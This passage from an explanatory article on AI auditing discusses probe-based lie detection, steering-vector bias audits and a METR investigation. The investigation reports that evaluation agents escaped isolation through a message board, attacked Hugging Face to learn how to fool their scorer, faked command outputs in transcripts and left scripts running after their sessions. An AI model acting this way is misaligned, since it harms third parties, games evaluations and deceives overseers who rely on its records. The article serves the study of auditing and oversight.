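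The probe stayed at about 0.50 with only the yes-or-no answers, however many queries it had. On average, the logit added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps details that later layers discard.

Access clearly mattered here, and having the weights would have helped far more than seeing the activations. An auditor with a copy of the model could run each query and compare the result with the developer's answer. The auditor would not need a probe but would have to be sure that the copy was the model in use. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights.

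**Lie detection.** The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The models classified statements as true or false, in some cases under instructions to deceive the user. The probe received the question and the reply but not those instructions.

Access to the layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Without access to any hidden layer, 3,000 example conversations gave a score of 0.90. With one layer, 100 examples gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. More data could therefore make up for most of the missing access. The benefit of access also depended on the model, because the reply text alone gave 0.91 for Google's Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral.

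Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on types of lies that were not in the training data. In one, a model falsely denied knowing something after the user revealed a harmful purpose. In another, a model under similar pressure gave a different answer than it did in neutral conditions. When the probes used all layers and the most training data, their average score fell from 0.99 on familiar types of lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. The probes for two models did no better than guessing on the changed answers. For probes that used hidden layers, adding training data beyond about 560 examples made performance on the new types worse.

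The probes may have learned to recognize a model that had been told to lie, since activations can carry traces of instructions that the probe never sees. A probe that did this would score almost perfectly on the original test and fail when nobody had told the model to lie. More access gave the probes more ways to learn such a shortcut. An auditor who relied on the 0.99 score would have been badly misled, and only a test on another kind of lie would have revealed the mistake.

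These results are lower limits on what each level of access allows because, as Goyal and colleagues say, a different method might do better with the same resources. Two of their tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the exchange rates they found may not apply to large models.

### Steering as an audit

To find out whether a model uses information that its activations contain, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, change the activations themselves. They find a direction v that represents gender or race, remove whatever the input already contributes along it, and add a chosen amount:

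h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

Here h is the original activation vector, ρ is its distance from a neutral point along the direction v̂ (v scaled to length 1), and λ runs from −1 to 1, which for gender are the masculine and feminine ends of the scale. If the model's probability of calling a loan applicant a bad risk fell steadily from 50 percent at λ = −1 to 40 percent at λ = 1, its sensitivity would be −5 percentage points per unit of λ.

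The team applied this to simulated decisions about criminal trials, loans, university admissions and medical questions. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, changing the stated gender of loan applicants shifted the bad-credit predictions by less than 1 point, while steering gave a sensitivity of about 5 points, to the disadvantage of men. For admissions and medical questions, both methods found little bias in most models, so steering doesn't always indicate bias.

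The trial results are harder to interpret. In each case, the only evidence was a statement by the defendant in either African American Language or mainstream English. The table shows how much more often the models convicted Black defendants. A negative number means they convicted white defendants more often.

| Model | Race implied by dialect | Race stated | Steering, dialect data | Steering, other data |
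|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul 7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

Cyberey and colleagues regard steering as more robust because its two versions always find bias in the same direction, while the two behavioral tests can differ widely. But two steering vectors can agree and both measure the wrong thing, because text in different dialects may also differ in formality or subject, and a vector computed from it could include those differences. For Saul 7B, a model trained on legal texts, the sensitivity fell by three quarters when the team computed the vector from other data. The behavioral and steering results are also not strictly comparable, since the behavioral results are differences between groups of real inputs and the steering results are rates of change.

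Nobody planted a bias in these models, so neither column can be checked against a known correct answer. The best support for steering comes from a further behavioral test, in which the bias in the outputs moved toward the steering estimate when the inputs contained strong indirect cues to gender. The internal test had apparently detected a dependence that the first set of prompts missed and better prompts later revealed. However, the models do favor Black defendants when the prompt states their race, and an auditor who reported only the steering results would miss that.

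### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

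METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The investigators relied mainly on a dump of more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or transcripts as the main motive for about 30. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to separate and that nobody had time to check the classifications in detail.

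The agents' actions support the conclusion independently of what they wrote. Within hours of setting up the board, they could calculate the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal flags. They wrongly expected the scorer to also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. Some set up scripts to report on the scorer after their own runs had ended, which could help only the other agents. This behavior makes much more sense if they were trying to fool the scorer than if they were trying to get answers.

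The records weren't fully reliable, because at least 96 transcripts contained faked command results. The agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The fakes that METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR acknowledges that it might not have noticed if this model had given a misleading account.

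The investigators also could not query the internal model that carried out most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behavior. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations into whether such behavior can be traced to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

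The investigators could have tested the motive directly if they had been able to run the model. They could have restarted copies of an agent from just before it joined the attack, in a sealed environment, and told some of them that the scorer checks only the flag. If the agents wanted to fool the scorer, those copies should have submitted their flags and stopped. This test requires no access to weights or activations. Internal access would have been more useful for checking whether the agents had motives they never wrote down, and training records would have been more useful for finding out where the behavior came from.

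### A comparison that would settle it

An auditor with the weights can run the model, and so can do everything that an auditor with an API can. The weights also determine how the model responds to every possible input. So when AuditBench's agent did worse with an internal tool than without it, the weights still contained the information it needed, but either the tool presented that information badly or the agent wasted its effort. The experiments so far therefore measure today's tools and the people or programs that use them. The results give auditors with little time a good reason to start with varied prompts, but no reason to think that the weights contain no further useful information.

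To separate the value of weights from the value of data, researchers would have to repeat the exercise by Marks and colleagues with several teams for each combination of access (weights, data, both or neither). Every team should have the same time, computing budget and best available output tools, so that teams with the weights can choose between methods. Some models should have no planted behavior, to measure false alarms. Others should have acquired their behavior through ordinary-looking training, for example from rewards that unintentionally favored it, without any documents that describe it.

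Researchers should also test discovery and confirmation separately. In one part of the study, auditors would start with no suggestions. In the other, they would receive several possible behaviors and have to identify the real one. If internal tools helped with the second task but not the first, the auditors' difficulty would be in coming up with the right hypothesis. Researchers could also ask auditors to predict the model's responses to new prompts, to check that they understood what they had found.

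If teams with weights but no data regularly found behaviors that equally skilled teams with only API access missed, that would show internal access helps with auditing. If they didn't, the result would apply only to the tools they used, and researchers would need to repeat the comparison as the tools improved.
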